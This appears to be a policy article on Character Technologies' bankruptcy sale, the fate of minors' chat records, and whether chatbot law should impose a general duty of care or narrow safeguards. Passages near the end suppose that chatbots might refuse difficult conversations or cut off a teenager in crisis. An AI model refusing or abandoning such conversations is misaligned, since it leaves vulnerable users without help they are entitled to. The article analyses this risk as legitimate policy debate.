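Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit, and investors' worries about lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits, while government investigations can continue. But a state that wins a penalty has to compete with the company's other creditors for the money that remains.

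The company asked to sell its assets under section 363 of the bankruptcy code. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of existing claims, which generally means the buyer gets the assets without the seller's liabilities. A family with an unpaid claim would seek payment from the proceeds instead of suing the new owner over what happened before the sale.

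Disney made the opening bid for part of the technology, offering $20 million for a licence. A year earlier, it had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over unauthorised use of Disney's characters. The licence deal excluded users' data and chats, so the dispute over children's conversations concerned the rest of the business. Character.AI had found another opening bidder for the rest, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. According to Dupré, this firm was incorporated on November 13, and Character Technologies presented its $10 million bid to the court the next day without naming its backer. The judge insisted that it name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

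The attorneys general who moved to block the sale objected that the records included chats from the 2.1 million minors' accounts. Those chats may be more revealing than a medical record, because a patient can decide what to tell a doctor, while a minor telling a chatbot a story may not realize that it discloses anything.

If a company's privacy policy ruled out transferring personal data, an American bankruptcy court can allow that data to be sold only after an independent ombudsman has examined the sale. This protection may not help Character.AI's users much, because the company's privacy terms were broad. California's new ban on selling children's chatbot data would have been more useful, but it doesn't take effect until July 2027.

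After the auction on December 1, Disney won the licence at its original price, and Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid more than three times its first offer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* disputes that the platform is being sold to a data buyer, since the new owner will run the site and adult users will keep their accounts and chats. Immersive Holdings would get the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fell through.

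The sale excludes under-18 accounts, which appears to meet the attorneys general's main demand. But it is unclear what happens to the chats of a user who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. On a plain reading, those chats would go to the buyer because the user is no longer under 18. The court still has to approve the sale and could prevent this by excluding any chat written when the user was under 18.

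Minors who claimed to be adults are harder to protect. Ofcom's research on social media found that a third of minors did so. If the same were true of this site, the 2.1 million accounts declared as minors' would be two thirds of the total, and the company would have recorded about a million more minors as adults. Its age checks have probably caught some of these. Deleting every American chat would protect the rest, but many adults would lose conversations they want to keep.

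### A duty of care or narrow rules

The main dispute over new laws is whether to impose a general duty of care, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, or to rely on transparency and narrow safeguards, as Ambrose argues for ITIF. Judges have long described reasonable care with a simple comparison. If a precaution costs B, and would prevent a loss L with probability P, a careful company takes it when

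B < P × L

Suppose extra reviewers for flagged chats would cost a provider $5 million a year, and a death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value American regulators use. The reviewers are worth paying for if they prevent more than

5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.38

deaths a year, or about one every two and a half years. Nobody knows whether they would. A jury would have to estimate the number after a death, when it is easy to think that the danger was obvious.

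This uncertainty can support a duty of care, although it is usually cited as an argument against one. Only the provider could measure P, because it has the chats, the classifier scores and the ability to run trials. Narrow rules give it little reason to look for dangers they don't mention, whereas under a duty of care, not knowing about a danger is a risk to the company as well as to its users. A general duty can also cover new features, such as a more lifelike voice, before lawmakers know about them.

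With safeguards aimed at documented harms, which Ambrose prefers, a company knows what to do, a regulator can check whether it did it, and adults keep a useful product. Vague liability could lead companies to end conversations with any sad teenager for fear of legal action. The California State Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025), for example, would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. Since a language model can produce almost any sentence with some probability, a cautious company might have excluded all minors. Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that result.

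Transparency is a weaker substitute than its supporters suggest, because parents can't do much with a high-level summary and a company can choose tests that its chatbot passes. It would work better if the law required companies to give outside researchers their full test results.

California nearly combined the two approaches. Successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier version of SB 1119 would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The legislature removed that duty, along with punitive damages, before the final vote. Industry groups had called the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, and one argued that it would cost start-ups disproportionately. The general duty was the least prescriptive part of the bill, however, and the long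 list of required settings stayed in.

Prosecutors lost more than families did when the general duty was removed from SB 1119. The act leaves other laws in place, so a family can still sue for negligence after a child is harmed. The duty would have let prosecutors act against a danger the act doesn't list before anyone was hurt. That seems a good reason to restore it, provided lawmakers also say which precautions are enough for the risks they already understand. Otherwise, companies would probably protect themselves by making their chatbots refuse difficult conversations.

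A chatbot can comply with either approach and still be clinically unsafe. Suppose a 15-year-old in California begins describing a suicide plan 58 minutes into a conversation. The default one-hour limit has no stated exception for a crisis, so the software could give her a hotline number and then end the chat. The company would have followed both the time limit and the referral rule, but she might feel that it had hung up on her. A sensible company would keep the chat open until she reached someone, but that might exceed the limit.

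Auditors are also poorly placed to catch such problems. They must describe how the company tested its precautions, but the law sets no standard for those tests, so a company could rely entirely on simulated teenagers. From 2028, operators must test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features. In the same sessions, they could ask teenagers who have received a crisis referral whether they called and, if so, what happened.
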